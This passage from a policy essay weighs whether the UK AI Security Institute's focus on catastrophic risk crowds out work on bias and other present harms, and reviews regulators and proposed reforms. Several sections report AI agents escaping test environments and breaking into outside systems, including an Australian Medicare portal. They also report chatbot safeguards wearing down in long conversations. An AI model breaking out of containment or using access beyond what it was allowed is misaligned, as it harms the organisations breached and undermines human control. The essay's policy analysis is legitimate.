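Reuel and colleagues left AISI's joint reports with developers out of their count because those reports deal with subjects such as biosecurity, so the study can't show directly whether one kind of testing replaces another. Someone could test this with their list of 186 reports. If the companies that added tests for weapons and hacking cut their reporting on bias more than the companies that didn't, the distraction hypothesis would have much stronger support.

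On present evidence, the claim that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out research on present harms has the most support, because AISI no longer publishes work on discrimination and several leading developers report less about it than they used to. But the evidence suggests that politics, commercial interests and a change in the questions researchers ask contributed more to this than catastrophic risk did. The claim that it crowds out funding is unproven, since the budgets show a large gap but not its cause. The claim that it crowds out public attention is probably wrong, at least for individual readers. If this is right, reducing AISI's work on catastrophe would probably not bring back the work on discrimination, because ministers would still have to want it and somebody would still have to pay for it.

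## Whether everyday and catastrophic harms are separate problems

Both sides usually treat documented harms and catastrophic risk as separate subjects that compete for the same money. The critics who wrote to Rishi Sunak in 2023 separated them by evidence, arguing that AI was already harming millions of people, while talk of danger from frontier systems was "speculation" about something remote. Defenders of AISI tend to separate them by responsibility, leaving discrimination and similar harms to others.

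People who call a danger speculative may mean that it has never hurt anyone, or that nobody has seen the behaviour that would cause it. Both were true of AI agents breaking into other people's computer systems in 2023, but neither is true now.

### A breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted website holding statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

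Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and that the incident may have affected three other government systems. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

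The Medicare breach was not a catastrophe. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese said the agent is not believed to have reached any personal information, and that OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had opened individual patients' records. Some caution is reasonable because part of this reassurance comes from OpenAI, which took 12 weeks to report the breach.

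The breach matters more as evidence about agents. DW reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three similar incidents, in which a Claude model had broken out and breached an outside organisation. Agents have therefore escaped in practice and not only in thought experiments, though critics can still say that nobody has seen one do serious damage.

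### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, meaning the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Their researchers found the flaws, which had always been there, while testing unreleased models.

The companies told the US government and have not published their methods. They are also moving their own systems to "post-quantum" standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

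Developers have reasons to make their models sound impressive, so it helps that a British official had already confirmed the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) also describes the joint statement as a strong sign that cryptography is not about to collapse.

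This was not a catastrophe either, and neither the companies nor the NCSC has reported any attack using the weaknesses. But it is the best example so far of what defenders of pre-release testing have in mind. Testers found a dangerous capability before the public could use it, which gave governments time to prepare. It is a weaker argument for AISI in particular, because the developers' own staff made the discovery and the NCSC heard about it from its American partner through classified channels.

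Forecasts about cyber-attacks have also become more specific. The head of the NCSC now expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). This forecast partly concerns old weaknesses that organisations left in place by buying "tech on the cheap".

### Chatbots and sexualised images

Prosecutors say frontier models have meanwhile caused more harm of the everyday kind. IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that Florida's attorney general announced an investigation into ChatGPT after someone allegedly used it to plan a school shooting in 2025. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October.

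The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped people towards suicide or violence or failed to discourage them, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states. The states still have to prove their case, including the difficult claim that a conversation with a chatbot contributed to a death.

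OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, a model that responds well to someone's first mention of suicide may respond badly after hundreds of messages.

Sexualised deepfakes come from general-purpose systems as well as specialised apps. At the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The European Union later amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

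In the same amendment, the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for deciding who gets benefits, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Lawmakers therefore acted within a year on a harm that millions of people could see on their phones, but delayed the rules for the type of harm in the Dutch childcare scandal.

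Some recent cases are hard to class as either everyday or catastrophic harm. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. But one of Breese's examples of present harm is a false intelligence report, involving AI, that could have escalated into warfare. The same defect, AI stating falsehoods with confidence, is a nuisance in a homework essay but could start a war if an officer believed the false claim.

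### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a theory of how everyday and catastrophic harms connect. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writers on the subject imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so.

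An "accumulative" catastrophe would build up from smaller harms, roughly like this:

1. Many different AI systems cause local damage, such as fraud, job losses or false news.
2. The damage spreads through connected parts of society, including the economy, politics and the military.
3. The problems make one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
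4. Institutions lose the ability to recover from trouble.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. Then an AI-driven cyber-attack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

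An example with invented numbers can show why the state of institutions would matter so much. Suppose a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening each year.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a severe shock | Shocks that end in collapse | Yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002% |
| Weak institutions | 2% | 1 in 100 | 0.02% |
| Weak institutions, half as many shocks | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |

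In this example, weak institutions make collapse ten times as likely even though AI has become no better at causing shocks. An institute that halved the number of shocks would halve the risk, though this would undo only part of the damage. In Kasirzadeh's story the final shock is a huge cyber-attack, which AISI's cyber evaluations are meant to help prevent. The accumulative theory therefore gives governments a reason to strengthen institutions while continuing to test for severe dangers.

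### How well the theory holds up

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one place spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This supports the claim that shocks spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and money. The theory is more convincing about catastrophes short of the end of civilisation, and Kasirzadeh allows for that weaker version.

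Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is complicated, and that researchers should look for warning signs and thresholds. That may be right as a research programme, but the paper deliberately sets no thresholds and leaves its proposed computer simulations to future work. For now, nobody can say how much a biased hiring tool changes the third column of the table. The Dutch scandal brought down a government, yet the Dutch state kept working, which suggests resilience at least as much as fragility.

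Critics of AISI also have a moral reason to be wary of the theory. If small harms matter because they weaken institutions, a wrongly accused family matters mostly as a contribution to some later collapse. A government following this logic would prioritize misinformation and attacks on banks, and might do little for a claimant whose case doesn't weaken public trust in institutions. Kamala Harris argued in 2023 that losing your healthcare is bad enough in itself. The case for helping people whom AI has already harmed doesn't depend on a theory of collapse, and may be stronger without one.

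### How broad AI safety research already is

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, approached the division by examining what safety researchers publish. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. To find research that the databases missed, they traced work related to 11 influential papers and added another 117 papers.

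They then read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not aim to make it safer, or applied only to one narrow field. That left 383 papers, about one in seven. They labelled each paper and sorted the risks into eight types.

The largest group deals with noise and outliers, where systems fail because their data are messy or unusual. The next largest concerns a lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains papers that address existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh (2025) says in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers explicitly addressed extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

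This is good evidence against the idea that "AI safety" simply means worrying about extinction. But the search method favours that result, because it would include a paper on making an image classifier more "robust" even though the engineer who wrote it may never have thought of the work as AI safety. The review also leaves out online forums and most papers that had not passed peer review, although much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place there. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. They ended the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review doesn't cover research done after governments started founding institutes.

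More importantly, an engineering literature can be broad without covering the critics' concerns. For example, a classifier that works on blurry photographs does not help a woman whose abusive partner has made explicit deepfakes of her.

In a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from companies and institutes, including AISI. They had collected the papers by July 2025. One of the two researchers labelled every paper from its title and abstract, so another reader might have sorted some differently.

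AI safety and AI ethics both study models that people can't interpret, unreliable benchmarks, secrecy about training data, weak governance and malicious use. The text of their papers has also become more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers, though researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain some of the recent similarity.

Ethics researchers do almost all the work on algorithmic management of workers, ways to challenge automated decisions, and companies' collection of data without consent, while safety researchers do almost all the work on systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they do. The critics' most practical demands, such as a way to get a wrong decision reversed, fall within ethics research and would probably stay there however much the two fields talked.

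### Whether one problem needs one institute

Even if everyday and catastrophic harms are connected, AISI shouldn't necessarily handle both. If safety covers every harm that weakens society, it excludes very little. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists, or roughly 17 per person for an institute with about 100 technical staff.

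A broad definition doesn't require treating all risks equally, though. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts, in three rounds in late 2025, to rate 24 risks by probability and severity, from familiar harms to unprecedented catastrophes. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists experts from the British and South Korean institutes among the participants. The ratings are still judgements, and experts on severe risks may rate their own subject highly. But ministers could use a common scale to explain why AISI studies one danger and not another. Peter Kyle gave only a brief explanation when he removed bias from its remit.

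A shared cause doesn't require a shared institution either. Cars cause both crashes and air pollution, but the engineers who test cars for crash safety don't also treat asthma. Kasirzadeh's 2024 paper recommends central control and international monitoring for decisive risks, comparable to the arrangements for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, it recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. AISI could fit into this arrangement without taking on welfare software, provided the sector bodies existed and AISI shared its findings with them.

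Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, however, warn against dividing the work too neatly. They describe a "compartmentalized coexistence" in which one group takes fairness, the other takes alignment, and neither considers how the two interact. Problems that belong to both can then go unaddressed. Defenders of AISI usually offer a compromise close to this one, and chatbot harms are a good candidate for a problem it would leave unaddressed.

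### What each side can still say

Critics can no longer accurately describe AISI's work as a whole as "speculative." They argue for starting with harms on record, and an AI agent breaking into a health agency's website is one. The scale of the feared events is still speculative. Breaking into a statistics portal is far from causing thousands of deaths, and none of the 2026 incidents described here involved a biological weapon. It may still be fair to call extinction "remote," but that word is getting hard to defend for attacks on infrastructure.

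This doesn't require critics to abandon their other arguments. The Medicare breach also supports their complaint about accountability, because the developer knew something the victim didn't and took a long time to pass it on. Kasirzadeh's 2025 article proposes a confidential system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on the one airlines use for near misses. It could collect reports of both escaped agents and dangerous chatbot conversations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which heard Michael Birtwistle's evidence on discrimination, has also proposed a ban on uncontrollable AI systems.

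Defenders of a narrow remit can still argue that other bodies should handle exam grading and benefit fraud checks. They can argue much the same about many nudification apps, which use open image models that anyone can download, so banning the apps is likely to do more good than another model evaluation.

The same reply is weak when applied to ChatGPT. AISI already tests OpenAI's newest models and their safeguards. A lonely teenager who keeps returning to the same conversation may wear those safeguards down without meaning to. AISI could test for this by using software to simulate a distressed user over several hundred messages and recording when the model's answers become dangerous. It has already studied emotional reliance on chatbots.

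Such a test would not show how many real users were at risk or whether the company's age checks worked, and AISI would need clinicians to judge the answers. But the test would use access AISI already has, and testing for this harm before release would help users more than a lawsuit after someone has died.

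## Whether other bodies cover the omitted harms, and what critics would change

A narrow remit for AISI is defensible only if other bodies are dealing with bias, privacy and wrongful decisions. Ministers said in 2025 that other bodies were doing so. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities involving AI, but none works only on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

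Three of the most important bodies that could cover the omitted harms gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records what they can do and what they can't afford to do.

### What three regulators told Parliament

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, which binds employers, service providers and public bodies. It also works on the Human Rights Act, which binds only public bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers any organisation that handles personal data, such as a company training a model or the maker of a health app. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act.

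| Regulator | AI harms it covers | Limits its witness described |
|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Discrimination by employers, services and public bodies | Same budget for ten years; no veto over new products |
| ICO | Misuse of personal data anywhere in the economy | No veto; no remit over data that isn't personal |
| Ofcom | Illegal content, and content harmful to children, on social platforms, search services and pornography sites | Some chatbots and image generators fall outside its remit; no power over legal misinformation unless it harms children |

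On paper, this leaves few harms that no law covers. Asked about gaps, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that nothing "immediately springs to mind" as falling outside all three regulators' remits, apart from some cases at the edge of Ofcom's own. An employer whose software rejects disabled applicants may well be breaking the Equality Act, whether or not the software uses AI. When Michael Birtwistle told the same committee that recruitment had no regulator of its own, he was describing a gap in supervision rather than in the law.

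William Malcolm of the ICO thought his office had enough power to step in when things go wrong. New legislation will also let it compel witnesses and order technical reports on AI systems at the provider's expense. But he accepted that foundation models raised open questions. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer can't simply delete one person's data from a trained model.

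Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said the commission was limited in tackling bias more by capacity than by its powers. It can demand the data behind a system it suspects of discriminating. But Stephenson said the long freeze in its budget amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, and she expected only a small cost-of-living increase. On that figure, its £17.1 million budget would need to be about £26 million to restore its original value. The gap of about £9 million a year is 14% of what AISI spends. The government had also promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its last spending review, but Stephenson said it did not do so with the EHRC.

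Ofcom is in a better position. It has around 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said it had the resources to keep up. But it estimates that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist.

Kyle's claim that others were handling these matters therefore looks reasonable for illegal online content and fair for personal data, but weak for discrimination, the subject he named when he narrowed AISI's remit.

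### Harms that nobody stopped in time

Baroness Chakrabarti asked the witnesses whether any of them could refuse approval for a new AI product. Stephenson and Malcolm said they could not. An organisation planning high-risk use of personal data must consult the ICO, but the ICO can't veto the plan. These regulators therefore mostly act after harm has occurred.

One of Stephenson's examples was child benefit. HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, had used automated checks to look for people who were still claiming after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person had not left for good. Some had come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. The fault was in the travel records, so testing the software in a laboratory would not have found it. Stephenson described social security as one of the less well-regulated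 areas.

Regulation has been similarly slow in policing. Stephenson said that British police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. A Home Office report in November 2025 covered a different use of facial recognition, searches of the police national database, where the algorithm's false match rate was as high as 9.9% for Black women.

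The EHRC can do a great deal once it takes up a case, but it is small and can help few people this way. It supported an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on for work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, did not recognise him. He could find no clear way to complain short of going to court, which he could not have afforded alone.

Ministers don't seem to have checked how many other gaps exist. In 2023 a Commons committee asked for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When Chi Onwurah asked about it on 25 February 2026, Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole. The government had instead looked for gaps harm by harm. It had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots and had sought powers to close that gap. Narayan agreed that he might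 be confident about gaps within his own department but not in other sectors.

Onwurah also asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government, giving benefits as an example. Narayan, the minister for AI, said that each department was responsible for its own systems and that the Government Digital Service shared good practice. He couldn't say what power the service had to enforce its standards, because that was outside his portfolio.

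### The programmes ministers pointed to

Besides the regulators, Kyle relied on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid for four projects in 2024. The Open University worked on fairer predictions about students, King's College London on bias in hospital software that warns of cardiac arrest, and the company Coefficient Systems on software that screens CVs. The Alan Turing Institute developed a toolkit for checking the fairness of language models in finance.

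These are sensible projects, and the one on CVs deals with a harm that critics often describe. But £400,000 across four projects is about £100,000 each, enough for one or two researchers for a year. Each project produced methods or tools that companies were free to ignore, and none gave rejected applicants anyone to complain to.

The Turing's priorities were changing too. Its researchers had long worked on AI's effects on society, and had written official guidance on AI ethics for the public sector and, with the ICO, on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. In 2025 its managers concentrated its work on health, the environment, and defence and security, and planned to close, complete or hand over many other projects, including some on online safety, housing and health inequality. That July, Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair asking the institute to put defence and national security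 at its core, and warned that ministers could review its long-term funding.

The Turing's managers had begun cutting projects before Kyle's letter, and the institute also had serious internal problems, so security was not the only cause. Universities can continue some of the work, and health remained a priority. Still, within five months of telling Parliament that AISI could leave bias to others, Kyle was pressing the Turing, one of those others, to concentrate on defence. This is better evidence of crowding out than anything in AISI's budget, although the priority that displaced other work was national security in general, and catastrophic AI risk is only part of that.

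### Widening AISI's remit

The most direct remedy is to put the missing subjects back into AISI's remit. If a small team there measured bias in frontier models, the regulators' evidence suggests what could happen next:

1. AISI finds that a model scores identical CVs differently when the names suggest different ethnic backgrounds.
2. It tells the EHRC and the ICO.
3. The EHRC asks employers which recruitment products run on that model, and demands data on whom they rejected.
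4. The ICO orders a technical report from a company that sells one of the products.

AISI would supply the early access to models and the engineers who understand them that regulators lack. Narayan told the committee that AISI already talks to Ofcom to help it apply its rules early.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily. A company may tolerate a private report on its weak safeguards but be much less willing to give access if the report could lead to a discrimination case. AISI might then lose access for its work on weapons as well. The plan also stalls at the third step if the EHRC has no staff to follow up.

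The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) proposed a bigger expansion, in which AISI would study the people, processes and decisions around advanced systems, as well as some systems well behind the frontier. It suggested starting with tools the government was piloting, such as Red Box, an AI assistant for civil servants. This would answer the complaint that AISI tests models in isolation, and ministers could arrange it without a new law. But a government institute reporting on the government's own software would need a firm guarantee that it could publish negative findings.

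Ministers have shown little interest in either version. In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI might take on binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She described AISI's work as research on cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

### A separate AI regulator

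The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a different remedy, an AI Bill and a new regulator, in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026). After more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, the committee of MPs and peers concluded that the law is "patchy and confused" and that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI.

The committee was particularly worried about liability for mistakes. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass this liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often weaker and less able to spot the danger. The hypothetical benefits office would be liable for the wrongful accusations, although only the supplier and the model's developer could examine how the tool worked.

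*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) proposes an independent statutory regulator that would take complaints about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The rules would depend on a system's risk, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). AI for shopping and event planning would face light rules, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Every company in the supply chain would have a duty to look for dangers, suited to its role. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for.

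These proposals would do most of what Birtwistle and the other critics asked for and would cover systems that AISI will never test. The best argument for them is Chakrabarti's comparison with medicines. Drug companies create jobs and do enormous good, and no developed country would go without a medicines regulator just because it also has privacy and equality laws.

The regulators were cautious. Breeze asked whether AI was more like medicine or electricity, a general technology whose dangers Parliament mostly leaves to the regulators of particular industries. He said Ofcom would want any co-ordinating body to leave Ofcom's subjects to Ofcom. Stephenson said AI "is not one thing" and that the government should begin by funding the existing regulators and helping them work together.

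Both have some interest in that answer, since a new body might take over their work or their money. But the medicines comparison does have a weakness, which the Ada Lovelace Institute identified in *Safety first?* while using the comparison. Regulators can judge a drug because they know who will take it, at what dose and for which illness. Nobody knows this about a general-purpose model. Prior approval therefore suits a tool for screening benefit claims much better than it suits the underlying model. The committee's proposal partly allows for this, because whether a system needed approval would depend on its risk to people's rights.

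A new regulator would also be slow to take effect. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first major duties on platforms took effect in March 2025, even though Ofcom already existed. A regulator starting from nothing would take longer. Ministers could meanwhile cite the planned regulator as a reason not to give the EHRC its £9 million.

### Why a rights committee would ban uncontrollable AI

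The committee's list of prohibitions begins with issues digital-rights groups have campaigned on for years, such as software that infers people's emotions and improper use of biometric data. It also covers artificial general intelligence and superintelligence where these systems risk very serious and widespread harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee's reason, as quoted by Rijo, is that the risks to human rights are so serious.

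European human-rights law requires states not only to avoid killing people but also to take reasonable steps to protect life from serious dangers they know about. It also gives people a right to an effective remedy. A court can order a company to change its software or pay compensation, but an order is of little use if the company can't control the system.

The members had also heard from people who worry about catastrophe. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, described opening a hearing with Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats from AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will not be able to control superintelligence, among the witnesses on 17 December. Alex Sobel, an MP for whom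 the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, became the committee's chair. But Rijo reports that ten members were present when the committee agreed the text under Alton's chairmanship, so the ban can't be attributed to one enthusiastic member.

The ban would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment, which arguably shows a capacity to evade control. If that counts, the ban could cover models already in use; otherwise, somebody has to set the threshold. The committee left the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation. A British ban could stop Google DeepMind from building such a system in London and anyone from selling it in Britain, but it would not stop development in California or China.

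Despite those problems, the proposal shows that one standard can cover both kinds of danger. The members judged each use of AI by how seriously it threatened people's rights, and put emotion-reading software and runaway systems on the same list. This supports Parliament dealing with both in one Act more than it supports AISI studying both.

### Legal powers for AISI within a wider system

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main proposal in 2024 was to make AISI part of a system of regulation. AISI would work with well-funded sector regulators on ways to test products in particular settings. Both would have a legal right to see models, their training data and supporting documents, and to get information on the energy, water and labour involved. Both could also block the release of a model or product that looked too unsafe. The institute's example was voice cloning, which criminals already used for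 fraud.

The institute gave one reason for these powers that doesn't appear in the critics' other statements. A developer can let AISI test one version of a model and then release another, which may behave differently after small changes. The institute called this a "bait-and-switch" risk. It may happen without any intent to deceive, and a voluntary tester has no right to insist on seeing the final version.

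The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that established safety regulators usually cost more than £100 million a year, and that AI's demand for skills and computing power could push the figure higher. It suggested charging the industry, as regulators of medicines and finance do. In a later proposal, it stressed that the new system would not require replacing AISI or existing laws, many of which could be part of it.

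A test can show that a model is dangerous, as most of the experts interviewed for the institute's *Under the radar?* agreed. A power to stop a model after a bad result is therefore easier to defend than a rule that a good result makes it safe to sell. This also helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the institute's request for these powers, which would give testers a veto even though the institute argues that present tests can't show whether an AI system is safe.

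Replying for the government in February 2026, Narayan said that AISI's access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world. He said he had seen no reason to change the institute's design but would keep this under review. Seven months later, AISI lost early access at Washington's request, and a British law might not have prevented this.

Enforcement powers could also damage the relationship with developers that makes AISI useful. Engineers who talk freely to an adviser may want a lawyer present if that adviser can block a launch. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating the people who investigate accidents from those who punish airlines. Britain could do the same by giving AISI the right to see models and another body the power to stop them.

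The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came close to this position in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs wrote that voluntary co-operation can't guarantee access, reports of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a danger. Besides legal access, the ten gaps they found include these:

- no independent check on companies' safety claims
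- too little control over models that companies use internally before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- weak protection for whistleblowers and inadequate ways to get compensation

The gap on "irreversible release" concerns open-weight models, where the power to block a model is useful only if someone uses it before release.

Most of these gaps concern frontier AI, but the MPs did not argue for a narrow focus alone. They wrote that no single approach was enough and thought Britain might need five at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The digital rights framework would give people protections and remedies, which is close to what the human-rights committee wanted.

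### What the government has proposed instead

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but Rijo reports that no dedicated bill has followed. Even the promised bill would have disappointed many critics. In evidence published by the UK Parliament in autumn 2025, a witness said that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

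Ministers have used a bill on cyber security instead. In September 2026 they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would come later, in secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

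Smith (2026) opposes the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* and explains how it could apply to developers abroad. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused.

This is the nearest Britain has come to compulsory testing. The later regulations will mostly determine whether AISI would do the testing and how far the powers would reach. Peers had proposed more specific amendments. One from Baroness Kidron, in a list that the UK Parliament published in August, would have given AISI and the data protection regulator a formal say in whether a digital service endangers public safety. Another was meant to establish whether the bill covered chatbots.

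Smith complains that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. Critics of AISI's remit made a similar complaint when Kyle changed it with a speech, and they should probably object here too, even if they like the powers. Smith also warns that regulation could leave Britain without access to the best models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The British delays happened before this clause existed, so it can't have caused them. The European figure suggests that stricter rules may add to them, although four percentage points is a small drawback if the rules work.

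For the critics, the larger problem is that the clause covers only cyber security, so it would not help a person wrongly accused by benefits software or rejected by a hiring tool unless a cyber incident was involved. The government has moved towards binding rules on AISI's subjects but not on those it removed from the institute's remit. Its other recent legislation is a partial exception. Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence* records a minister telling MPs in May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government power to bring unregulated chatbots under online safety rules.

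The government had two months to answer the human-rights committee. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments, and a group of organisations and experts has written to the prime minister and the minister for AI to protest. The business committee's report is less than three weeks old, and ministers normally have until mid-January to answer it. Andy Burnham's four principles of 30 November cover some of the same subjects, such as reporting incidents and letting independent experts check developers' work. None of them includes a right to appeal against an automated decision.

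### Which remedies answer which objections

The remedies would do different amounts for each complaint about AISI:

| Objection | Widen AISI's remit | Create a separate regulator | Give AISI powers in a wider system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI leaves out documented harms | Partly, for bias in frontier models | Yes, if it has enough money and can inspect public bodies | Partly, mostly through the other regulators |
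| Testing models in isolation misses harm in use | Only if AISI also studies real users | Yes, for the systems it inspects | Yes, if AISI and sector regulators design tests together |
| Institutes adopt developers' view of risk | Partly, by adding other specialists | Partly, since it would not need companies' consent | Partly, since AISI would no longer need consent either |
| Narrow remits weaken legitimacy | Partly, if the public has a say in the new remit | Largely, through an Act and a place to complain | Partly, because Parliament would vote on its powers |

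No remedy fully answers the objection about developers' influence, because a regulator can become too close to an industry as easily as an institute can. A right of access gives AISI one less reason to please companies, but it doesn't change where AISI recruits its staff or which dangers they find interesting.

In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute set out five tests for the government's planned AI bill. One of them, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), was who decides what "safe AI" means. The two parliamentary committees lean towards different answers. The business committee wrote that decisions about which risks to accept must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. The human-rights committee wanted oversight by a body independent of ministers.

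Decisions about a dangerous frontier model may involve secret intelligence and a dispute with Washington, so it makes sense for ministers to make them and answer to MPs. But ministers should not judge software that screens benefit claims or matches faces for the police, because their own departments use it.
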